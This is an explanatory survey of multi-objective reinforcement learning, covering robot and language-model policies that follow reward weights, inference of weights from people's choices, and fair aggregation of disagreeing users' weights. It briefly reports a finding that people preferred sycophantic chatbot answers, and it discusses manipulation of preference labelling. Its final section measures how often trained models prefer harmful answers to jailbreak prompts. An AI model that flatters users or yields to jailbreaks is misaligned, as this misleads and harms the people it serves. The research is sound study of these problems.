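Training steps used to practise with one set of weights are not available for practising with another. If nearly everyone will use the original weights, it makes sense to explore under those. A designer who expects users to choose weights from the whole range has more reason to explore more widely.

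### Tuning weights on a robot

Weight-conditioned policies are useful in robotics, where weights that work well in simulation often work poorly on the real robot. In *AMOR*, a Disney Research paper, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained robots and animated characters to copy recorded movements. Six rewards measured how closely parts of the body followed the recording, and a seventh favoured smooth motion. Each training episode used a new random set of weights.

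With equal weights, a two-legged robot shook noticeably more during a dance than its simulated version did. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the shaking. A double pirouette needed weights that changed during the movement, with a high weight on velocity at the start to build up rotation and more weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the robot. Training had taken about five days, so retraining after every adjustment would have been impractical.

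A policy trained only for equal weights learned faster than the flexible policy, and it still had a higher total reward under those weights when training stopped. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

They also trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment. Its reward was higher when a network had more difficulty distinguishing simulated movement from recorded human movement. The average error in joint position was 10.02 degrees with equal weights and 9.55 degrees with the weights the policy chose, though a well-tuned fixed set might have achieved part of the same gain. The policy chose weights to make movement realistic, so its choices don't measure how much anybody values smoothness compared with accuracy.

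*PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether a humanoid robot's policy follows the weights it is given. One of the tasks is getting up after a fall, where saving energy conflicts with withstanding a push. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated trials at each setting. The baseline is an existing method with fixed weights.

| Weight on saving energy | Average energy (J) | Still standing after a strong push |
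|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 463 | 62.2% |
| 0.75 | 481 | 68.0% |
| 0.50 | 518 | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 583 | 92.0% |
| 0.00 | 666 | 96.6% |
| Baseline | 550 | 69.2% |

Both measures change in the intended direction at every step, and equal weights beat the baseline on both. But equal changes in weight don't have equal effects. Lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.25 adds 16 percentage points to the success rate, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0 adds fewer than 5.

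In a walking task, raising the weight on stability shortened the average stride from 0.79 to 0.42 metres and reduced the deviation after a push from 0.85 to 0.23 metres. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained separate policies, each for a single weight setting, and their plots show comparable results from the shared policy. They switched the weights during a simulated task without making the robot fall, and got the expected trade-offs on a real robot.

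Part of this success may come from letting the user weight only the two conflicting objectives, while the rewards for basic competence and natural movement always count in full. Friedman and Fontaine's particle had no such fixed rewards, so with no weight on time, its best policy was never to move.

### New environments

A policy may obey its weights in the environment where it trained but not in others. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on six simulated tasks in which conditions such as gravity, wind, friction and the masses of a robot's limbs changed after every training episode. For each test environment, they divided the algorithm's hypervolume by the best known hypervolume, so a score of 1 means the algorithm matched the best known result.

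| Task | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

The losses look somewhat larger than they are because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. A 20% shortfall on each of three objectives cuts the volume by about half. Even so, 0.07 is very poor. When Teoh and colleagues left one Mario stage out of training, the agents scored close to zero on it, although it looked much like stages they had practised.

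The recorded routes in the lava grid give some idea of whether the agents obeyed their weights, which hypervolume can't show. An agent trained only in that layout took an efficient route under each of three settings of the weights on avoiding lava and saving time, while an agent trained across many layouts wandered at random.

Weights were still useful in the hopping task. Teoh and colleagues scored every agent on the standard single reward, which mostly favours forward speed. Several multi-objective agents beat an agent trained on that reward. On ordinary ground, one of them scored best with a weight of 0.84 on speed. On slippery ground, it did best with 0.52 on speed and 0.40 on keeping its body high, which stopped it from leaning forward and slipping. Someone has to find those weights by trying them in each environment. The single-reward agent had as many attempts, but it used the same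 behaviour in all of them.

### Mixing models and requesting scores

For language models, the simplest approach is to train a separate model for each weight setting. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed about 102 hours on a graphics processor to do this for a 7-billion-parameter model with 11 weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness. Two earlier methods cut this time to about a fifth.

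Rewarded soups (Ramé et al., 2023) trains several copies of the same model, each on one objective, then averages their parameters in proportion to the weights given to the objectives. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless one, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Two objectives need only two training runs, but the averaged models are never trained, so the method relies on averaging to produce a good compromise between the two copies. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each copy on an uneven mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward.

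Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, needs only one model. It scores existing answers on each objective, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the matching answer. It then converts a user's weights into target scores, and the model writes an answer to match. The conversion requires an estimate of each reward's range, and a person could request a pair of high scores that no answer can achieve. The model learns mostly by imitating scored answers, so it has no direct way to improve on them.

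### Weights in the prompt

More recent methods write the weights into the prompt and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for following them. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way at 11 evenly spaced settings, once for humour against helpfulness and once for harmlessness against helpfulness. It then checked whether the balance between the two rewards changed in the same order as the weights.

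| Method | Order correlation, humour–helpfulness | Order correlation, harmlessness–helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour–helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness–helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Model for All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.26 |

The advantage over rewarded soups is in the quality of the answers, since both methods obey the weights almost equally well. With 11 settings there are 55 pairs, and a correlation of 0.96 means that one pair was in the wrong order. The correlation measures only the balance between the rewards. If a user asked for more of the first reward and the model went from (5, 5) to (4, 1), the balance would shift towards the first even though both rewards had fallen.

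He, Yang and colleagues reward the model for a high weighted sum and penalise it when its rewards differ too much from the weights themselves, so the weights also serve as targets for the rewards. If the returns in the four-policy task are divided by 10, C becomes (0.8, 0.3), which is closer to weights of (0.75, 0.25) than any other policy is. The penalty alone would therefore select C, which a weighted sum can't do. But it would also prefer C to a policy with (0.9, 0.9), which is better on both objectives. The weighted-sum part of the training works against that preference.

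A person who asks for an answer that is 75% funny and 25% helpful may well mean proportions, while someone who says that a unit of humour is worth three units of helpfulness means an exchange rate. He, Yang and colleagues trained an agent that divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, and report that ordinary weighted-sum training often let one activity dominate. They count this as a failure to follow the weights. But if the weights are exchange rates, an agent that spends all its time on the activity that yields more weighted reward can be following the weights correctly.

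The model also handled weights that were not included in training, with no obvious drop in performance. This was a fairly easy test, because when there are two objectives and training covers every step of 0.1, any new weight is within 0.05 of one used in training.

Which reward weights a model trains on can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed ways of choosing them, and found that drawing most weights from the middle of the range worked best for trading off harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts how weights are chosen during training. Before each update, it tests the model on a small batch of weights, then makes those with low weighted scores more likely in the next batch. The weights go into the prompt as an ordinary instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

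MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed choices on both pairs of objectives. It had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs that Lee and colleagues tested, including a summarisation task. It took about 9 hours of processor time, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 20.1 for Rewards-in-Context. On the two assistant pairs, it also had the highest reward under the requested weights, which is better evidence than hypervolume that a policy follows the weights it is given.

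The rule for choosing weights isn't ideal, because a low score doesn't always mean the model needs more practice. In the four-policy task, the best possible score is 10 at either end of the range but only about 6.4 at w = 4/11. A perfect policy would score lowest there, so the rule would keep selecting that weight even though the policy had nothing left to learn. Comparing each score with the best possible one would avoid this, but nobody knows the best possible score for a language model's answers.

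One of MAESTRO's examples shows the effect of the weights. A user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, which is reasonable when helpfulness has no weight.

Some methods fail when different reward models score their answers. Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the results of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had learned the quirks of particular reward models. In the summarisation task, the rewards for a good summary and a faithful one were nearly independent, so there was little for any controller to trade off, and many weight settings scored lower on both rewards than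 some other setting did.

A natural baseline for all of this work is a plain instruction to a model without special training. Lee and colleagues changed only the objectives in the prompt to a pair their trained model hadn't seen in training, and its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the baseline's. Both models were based on LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, and current models may follow such instructions much better without special training.

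*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers a small model by changing its internal activity and compares the result with naming the desired values in the prompt. It tests six mixtures of four values with 100 questions each and scores every answer on all four values, so it can detect changes in values that were not requested. But the target pattern treats all positive weights alike. A request for 0.9 of one value and 0.1 of another has the same target as a request for equal amounts, so the score measures which values the model emphasises but not how much.

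### What obedience depends on

For a policy to obey its weights, its training data must include the behaviour that earns a high reward under those weights. On four tasks with a simulated dog, Nauman and colleagues gave one agent extra records from the other tasks and another agent extra rewards for its own records. Both learned their original task better than an ordinary agent, and an agent given both did best. This suggests that extra records and extra rewards help in partly separate ways, although the experiment didn't directly measure whether agents obeyed their weights.

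The network must also be large enough to represent several behaviours. Training on varied rewards brought no gain on the original tasks when the part of the network that estimates value had about 0.3 million parameters, but a clear gain when it had 2.5 million. The network's structure may matter too. Li, Wang and colleagues divided their robot's policy among five sub-networks and used a fixed formula to mix them according to the weights. Replacing the formula with a learned mixing rule lowered hypervolume by about 2% in fall recovery and by 30% in walking.

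More objectives make both requirements harder to meet. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 settings, three allow 66 and seven allow 8,008. The clearest evidence of obedience comes from tasks with two objectives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* tested games with three objectives each, and found that six of the nine rank correlations were clearly positive. AMOR shows that tuning seven weights can be useful in practice, but its main numerical test of obedience varied only the weight on smoothness.

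Requests close to the training weights are usually safer, but numerical distance can be misleading. In the four-policy task, a policy trained only at w = 0.35 would have learned only B and would fail at 0.37, just across a threshold. Before relying on a new setting, a designer can check the training data for episodes with roughly the returns that setting should produce. If there are none, the policy has probably had no chance to learn the requested behaviour.

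## Inferring the weights from people's choices

Even if a policy follows the weights it is given, someone still has to supply the right ones. Few people can say how many units of one objective a unit of another is worth, but most can say which of two results they prefer. If a weighted sum describes what a person wants, each choice limits what their weights can be.

### What a choice rules out

In the four-policy task, someone who prefers D (7, 6) to A (10, 0) has a w below 2/3, the threshold between those two policies. If they also prefer D to B (0, 10), their w is above 4/11. D is the best of the four policies for every w between those limits, so these two preferences are enough to choose a policy.

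Other questions about the same policies could still narrow the range. A person who follows a weighted sum prefers C to B at weights above about 0.47, A to B above 0.5, and C to A below 0.6. The extra precision would matter if a fifth policy with returns of (9, 4) became available. Its score is 4 + 5w, which is higher than D's when w is above 0.5. The person's choice between A and B, neither of which they want, would therefore show whether to switch from D to the new policy.

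*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a system that only has to pick one of several answers a language model has written to a prompt, based on the user's comparisons of some of them in pairs. The paper notes that methods for recovering the weights themselves often need many questions in practice.

People's behaviour can also be evidence of how they weight different rewards, because a person demonstrating a task chooses among the actions available. Inferring rewards from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) models experts who care about the same features but have different private weights, so they behave differently in the same environment.

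### Allowing for mistakes

People misread questions and change their minds, so most methods treat a choice as evidence about the weights and not as a strict limit. The usual logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model, makes mistakes more likely when two options have similar scores:

P(D over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of D − score of A))

D's score minus A's is 6 − 9w, which is 1.5 at w = 0.5 and −1.2 at w = 0.8. The person therefore chooses D with probability 0.82 if w = 0.5 and 0.23 if w = 0.8. Suppose an analyst considers only these two weights and starts with equal odds. After one choice of D, the probability that w = 0.5 is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.23), or 78%. A second, independent choice of D would raise it to 93%. Asking the same person again may not provide independent evidence, though, because they may remember their answer.

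The size of the returns affects how much an answer changes the model's probabilities. If every return were ten times as large, nobody's preferences would change, but a single choice of D would raise the probability of w = 0.5 to more than 99.99%. The analyst therefore has to scale the returns to match how consistently people choose.

### Choosing the next question

A useful question is one whose answer is hard to predict and depends on the weights. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) average each answer's probability over the current beliefs about the weights, then ask the question whose less likely answer has the highest probability. The table applies this rule to the analyst who starts with equal odds on 0.5 and 0.8.

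| Question | Chance of choosing the first option at w = 0.5 | At w = 0.8 | Average chance of the less likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D or A | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| C or A | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C or D | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| C or B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| D or B | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The rule selects the choice between D and A. However, it would give a choice between two identical policies the highest possible score, 0.50, even though the answer would reveal nothing. Calculating the expected information from each answer avoids this problem. By that measure, the choice between A and B is slightly better than the one between D and A (0.30 bits against 0.27), because choosing B would almost rule out w = 0.8.

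### Learning the rewards, then the weights

MORAL also learns the rewards that it weights, one from each of several experts' demonstrations. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, and repeatedly trains a policy on the distribution's average weights, has a person compare two recent episodes, and updates the distribution. To keep one answer from ruling out too many weights, it divides each learned reward by the return of a policy that imitates the corresponding expert.

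In one test, a simulated agent had to help six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher within 75 steps. A programmer wrote the reward for using the extinguisher, and the system learned the reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. With weights inferred from 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A well-known method that learns a single reward directly from comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent only 12 steps there, even with 1,000 comparisons. But that method had neither the demonstrations nor the written reward, so the difference in the number of comparisons overstates the benefit of inferring weights.

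In a larger test with deliveries, people to help and tiles to clean, asking more selected questions gave a better match to the requested priorities. With random questions, 50 answers gave a worse match than 25. Making 10% of the answers random made the match considerably worse, but selected questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with no random answers. A program gave all the answers in these experiments, and real people's mistakes may be less random.

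Peschl and colleagues also tried to teach the agent to break vases by always preferring the episode with more breakages. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both experts had avoided vases and no combination of their rewards favoured breaking them. This protects against a malicious user only if every learned reward is safe. For the same reason, MORAL can't learn a legitimate preference from comparisons if its rewards don't cover it.

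### Weights from recorded choices and scores

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) estimated weights from existing records of people's choices between chatbot answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo first compared pairs of answers on each of 12 principles, such as factuality and conciseness, and Williams trained a separate model for each principle to predict those judgements. A logistic regression then found the weights on the 12 models' scores that best predicted which answers people had preferred. This is the same choice model as before, with 12 scores in place of two returns.

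Sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) was the only principle with a negative weight. Williams concludes that people preferred the more sycophantic answers. A designer may not want to train a chatbot on that preference, even if the estimate is accurate. Williams suggests setting this weight by hand instead, which makes the predictions of people's choices slightly worse but may produce a better chatbot.

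In tests with a small model, the estimated weights brought no clear benefit. The weighted sum did about as well as using only the median or the lowest score, which requires no weights. All three methods beat a single model of overall preference, so most of the gain probably came from judging the principles separately.

Yang and colleagues, whose envelope update trains one policy for all weights, also tested whether that policy could help recover hidden weights from numerical scores. Their system keeps the policy fixed, tries different weights as inputs, and moves towards those that produce the highest total reward on the new task. In the fruit-tree task, where only one of six nutrients counted, the system assigned between 0.75 and 0.96 of the weight to the right nutrient after 15 episodes.

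The results for Super Mario Bros. were weaker. After 100 episodes, the weight on the right objective ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, and in two of the five versions a wrong objective had a larger weight than the right one. When only defeating enemies counted, for example, the system put a weight of 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies. Yang and colleagues call the overall match good. The method also needs a numerical score for every episode, which a program can provide more easily than a person can.

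### A designer's weights as evidence

Writing a reward is also a choice. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the weights a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward exactly as written may drive through lava.

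Their method assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) is proportional to e^(β · true return)

The true return is what the written weights would achieve in the training environment, judged by the true weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The system then infers a probability distribution over the true weights from the written ones. Alice's maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so any weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the missing penalty is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

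Suppose a designer tests the four policies and sets w = 0.55, which selects D. Any weight between 4/11 and 2/3 would also select D. If the policy with returns of (9, 4) then becomes available, a system that treats 0.55 as exact will switch to it, because it scores 6.75 and D scores 6.55. A system that considers the whole range will calculate that the new policy could be anywhere from 0.55 points worse than D to 0.67 points better.

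Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot cautious by having it plan for the worst plausible weights. The result depends on the baseline the robot compares its options with. If the baseline is D, switching risks a loss of 0.55, so the system should stay with D. If the baseline is the new policy, staying with D risks a loss of 0.67, so the system should switch. In their tests, the baseline that worked best was typical behaviour in training, which here is D.

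The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in simple simulated maps. It did less well when it saw the terrain only through a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that asking the designer about unfamiliar situations will be essential. They didn't test the method with human designers, whose mistakes may follow patterns that the method doesn't model.

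### One environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make rewards easier to write. A designer usually adjusts one set of weights until it works in every training environment, but a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Their method lets the designer choose separate weights for each environment and then infers the true weights from all of them.

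Suppose a designer wants policy D in two environments, one offering only A and D and the other only B and D. The designer could write a weight of 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Each weight selects D in its own environment but would select the wrong policy in the other. Taken as evidence, the first design implies that w is below 2/3, and the second implies that it is above 4/11. Any weight between those bounds selects D in both environments.

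Ratner and colleagues compared separate and joint design in two main studies, and every participant tried both methods. In one study, 30 people set weights for a grid world with five training maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average across the studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, or lost return, in new environments. Participants also rated its ease of use 84.6% higher.

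Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from designing separately. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the inference to the joint designs too, and separate design still had significantly lower regret. In further studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, the average reductions fell to 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each map was nearly as hard as the whole problem.

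Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct path and asked them to find weights that would reproduce it, so the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The studies therefore show that separate design helps people turn a known goal into weights, but real designers often have to work out the goal as well.

### Personal weights for language models

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) infer a user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons. They first use many users' choices to learn a set of base rewards that everyone shares. For a new user, they keep those rewards fixed and estimate only the weights. They pick the comparisons for which the predicted choice varies most among the weights that are still plausible. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

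In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices were used to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the remaining 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version tailored to those weights. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The test didn't include answers tailored to a different person, so some of this gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

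People's choices may also reveal more about what they want than their descriptions do. In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues used instructions people had written about how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers based on these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. Answers based on inferred weights did so 76.7% of the time with five choices and 80.2% with ten. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and much of the preference data was synthetic.

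The inferred weights can predict choices well without having a clear meaning of their own. Suppose a user has weights of 3 and 1 on two learned rewards, f and g. Weights of 2 and 1 on f + g and f − g give exactly the same total, so we can't tell from the user's choices which description is right. Saying that the user cares three times as much about f as about g makes sense only if somebody has already fixed what f and g measure.

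Some methods called preference-based don't infer the weights, but learn the rewards from comparisons made under known weights. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a weight vector to every comparison, so the label records which episode is better under those weights. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that each answer constrains only one weighted combination of the rewards, so their system asks each teacher to judge under several slightly different weights. It doesn't infer how to weigh the teachers against one another.

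### When choices mislead

A choice between options that are equal on an objective provides no evidence about that objective's weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, reproduce a question about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Patient A has three elderly dependants, has waited five years and works 10 hours a week. Patient B has no elderly dependants, has waited one year and works 30 hours a week. Each would gain 25 years of life, so the answer provides no evidence about the weight on life years. It also can't separate the weights on dependants, waiting time and working hours, because the patients differ on all three.

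Leaving out an objective can distort the weights on the others. Suppose someone's true weight is 0.8, but policy A is noisy, and the noise is as bad for them as losing 3 points. D then scores 1.8 points more than A, so they choose D 86% of the time. A model that leaves out noise fits these choices only with w = 0.47. Asking the person to choose between D and A more often would make the analyst more confident in the wrong weight, and the analyst might then reject a quiet version of A that this person would prefer to D.

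The logistic model can also treat a consistent preference as noise. Someone who likes C best will choose it over both D and A, which no weighted sum can explain. If the analyst asks both questions equally often, the best-fitting weight is about 0.61. D has the highest score at that weight, so the system would choose D for a person who has repeatedly chosen C over D.

Choosing questions carefully doesn't solve these problems. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose decisions followed rules that the fitted model couldn't represent, and selected questions did no better than random ones when the mismatch was large. They also simulated people whose moral preferences changed during the questioning. Performance with selected questions recovered well when there were few features, but with many features and a drastic change, it was no better than with random questions and sometimes worse. Each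 selected question depends on earlier answers, which may no longer reflect what the person thinks.

Forcing people to choose can create misleading evidence too. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two options are equally good or that they can't compare them. Existing methods often discard "can't compare" answers as a failure to decide. Drago and colleagues treat them as a sign that the objectives conflict, and their model makes them more likely when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. This avoids assigning people an exchange rate they don't have, but it makes estimation harder. They prove that no model with the properties they want can guarantee a convex fitting problem, so the fitting may settle on a poor solution.

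The wording of a question can matter even when a language model answers it. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a tutoring system that asks a model to rate six styles of answer for each request. Asking which style would serve the student worst captured how users' preferences changed from one question to the next better than asking which would serve the student best. Because preferences change in this way, one set of weights may not suit a user in every situation.

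An analyst can check the estimated weights by using them to predict answers to questions not used in the estimate. These questions should involve different trade-offs. In the noisy policy example, w = 0.47 correctly predicts how often the person chooses D over A. But it predicts that they will choose A over B 34% of the time, when the actual rate is 95%.

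## Who chooses the objectives and the weights

Even when a system learns its weights, people still have to decide which outcomes count, how to measure them, which weights to allow, whose choices to use as evidence, and who may change the weights once the system is in use.

| Decision | Hand-set weights | Weight-conditioned policy | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes count | Designer | Designer | Usually the designer |
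| How to measure them | Designer | Designer | Designer, or people whose judgements train the reward models |
| Which weights to allow | Designer picks one set | Designer picks the range used in training | Analyst picks the range to consider |
| Whose choices serve as data | Nobody's, beyond the designer's own judgement | Nobody's | Whoever the analyst asks |
| Who can change the weights in use | Nobody, without retraining | Whoever holds the control | Whoever answers later questions, if the system keeps asking |

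The first two rows are nearly the same for all three methods. Williams could detect people's preference for sycophantic answers only because sycophancy was already on the list of 12 principles. A user of a weight-conditioned policy can choose any weights on speed and fuel, but can't ask for less noise if the designer didn't include noise as an objective.

### When two people disagree

Suppose two people share a system that must follow one of the four policies. The first person's weight is 0.4 and the second's is 0.9. The average is 0.65, which selects D. The second person prefers A, which scores 9 at a weight of 0.9, compared with 6.9 for D. If the second person reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.7, which selects A. The first person's score then falls from 6.4 to 4.

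The first person can retaliate by reporting 0.3, which brings the average back to 0.65 and restores D. The result is the same as if both had been honest, but the reports no longer show what either person wants.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in participatory budgeting, where residents propose how to divide public money. Budget shares add up to 1, as weights do. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call the average of the proposals "easily manipulated". De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, give an example with two voters and two projects. One voter wants to spend everything on the first project, and the other wants an even split. The average gives the first project 75%. If the second voter instead proposes nothing for the first project, the average becomes the even split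 they wanted.

Averaging still looks fair because, as de Berg and colleagues explain, it has the same result as giving each voter an equal part of the budget to spend as they like. But someone has to decide what to average, and that decision can change which option is selected even when each calculation treats the two people equally. One person's weight of 0.4 values a unit of the first objective at 2/3 of a unit of the second, and the other's weight of 0.9 values it at 9 units. These exchange rates average about 4.8, which corresponds to w = 0.83 and selects A. Expressing the rates as units of the first objective per unit of the second gives 1.5 and 0.11, and their average corresponds to w = 0.55 and selects D.

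Averaging can also neglect a minority. Suppose a third person joins, with a weight of 0.9. The average weight is now 0.73, so A wins, with scores of 4 for the first person and 9 for each of the others. D would give them 6.4, 6.9 and 6.9. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 overview describes the generalised Gini function, which puts more emphasis on whoever does worst. It sorts people's scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds the results. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, D gets 6.65 and A gets 6.5, so D wins. Nash social welfare, which multiplies the three scores together, gives about 305 for D and 324 for A, so A wins. The Gini weights are also set by hand, and making them more nearly equal would select A too.

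### Rules that resist exaggeration

Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate. Freeman and colleagues build on a 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin for choices along a single line, such as the weight between two objectives. One such rule adds fixed imaginary reports, called phantoms, to the real ones and takes the median of them all. With two people, evenly spaced phantoms are at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the real reports are 0.4 and 0.9, the median of the five numbers is 0.5, which selects D. Raising the second report to 1.0 doesn't change the median. The second person could change it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it further from the weight they want.

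This protection can move the result away from the average. If the two reports are 0.5 and 1, the rule returns 0.5, although the average is 0.75. De Berg and colleagues prove that any rule that rewards honesty, treats all people equally and all objectives equally, and has no sudden jumps must sometimes differ from the average. The difference on one weight can reach at least 0.25 when there are two objectives and at least 1/3 when there are three.

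Where to place the phantoms is another value judgement. Freeman and colleagues describe a vote in which 100 people want the whole budget to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another. The plain median gives the first project everything, while evenly spaced phantoms give it 100/199 of the budget, in proportion to its support. De Berg and colleagues cite a proof that, with more than two options, no rule under which voters gain nothing by lying can both guarantee this kind of proportionality and make every change that would help someone and hurt nobody.

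These papers assume that people want the final weights to be as close as possible to their own. This is a reasonable assumption for a weighted sum of two objectives, because moving the weight further from a person's own never selects a policy they like better. With three or more objectives, the closest weights may not select the policy that suits a person best.

People can also exaggerate their preferences when they compare answers and never see a weight. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers, the people whose comparisons train a model, each want the finished system to suit their own preferences. The paper proves that in the worst case, one dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, the labeller pulls the system away from what the others want by pretending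 to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Without further assumptions, preventing this manipulation can greatly reduce the average benefit. A classic theorem about voting shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that any training method that k labellers cannot manipulate achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit.

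Their remedy is to estimate each labeller's weights separately, take the median for each feature, and allow for error in the estimates. Labellers then have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. However, the proof assumes that a policy can reach any combination of features within their ranges, which is false in the four-policy task because no policy returns (10, 10). The guarantee therefore covers people who disagree about which features are good, but not the harder case where the objectives conflict. The results are also purely theoretical and don't show how often real labellers misreport.

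### A voting rule nobody chose

Honest people can also get a result that none of them would have agreed to, if the training method combines their answers in a way nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person answering.

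They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. The company asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, a loss of 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

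Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual logistic model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option. The proof assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

Under this rule, options that nobody would choose can affect the winner. Suppose half the people have a weight of 0.4, half have a weight of 0.9, and nobody makes mistakes. Among the four policies, D wins 67% of its comparisons on average and A wins 50%, so the model ranks D first. Now add two policies with returns of (9, 0) and (8.5, 0). Everyone prefers A to both of them, so A's average rises to 70%. People with a weight of 0.9 also prefer both to D, so D's average falls to 60%, and the model ranks A first. Averaging people's weighted scores would select D in both cases. The person who decides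 which answers to compare can therefore change the trade-off without changing any weights.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone preferred the option they chose. The ranking learned from comparisons still matches the average benefit under some conditions, for example when hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every option.

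They also tested the effect on a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. For half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the more harmless one. When a model is trained on both halves, its training data doesn't include which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

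| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

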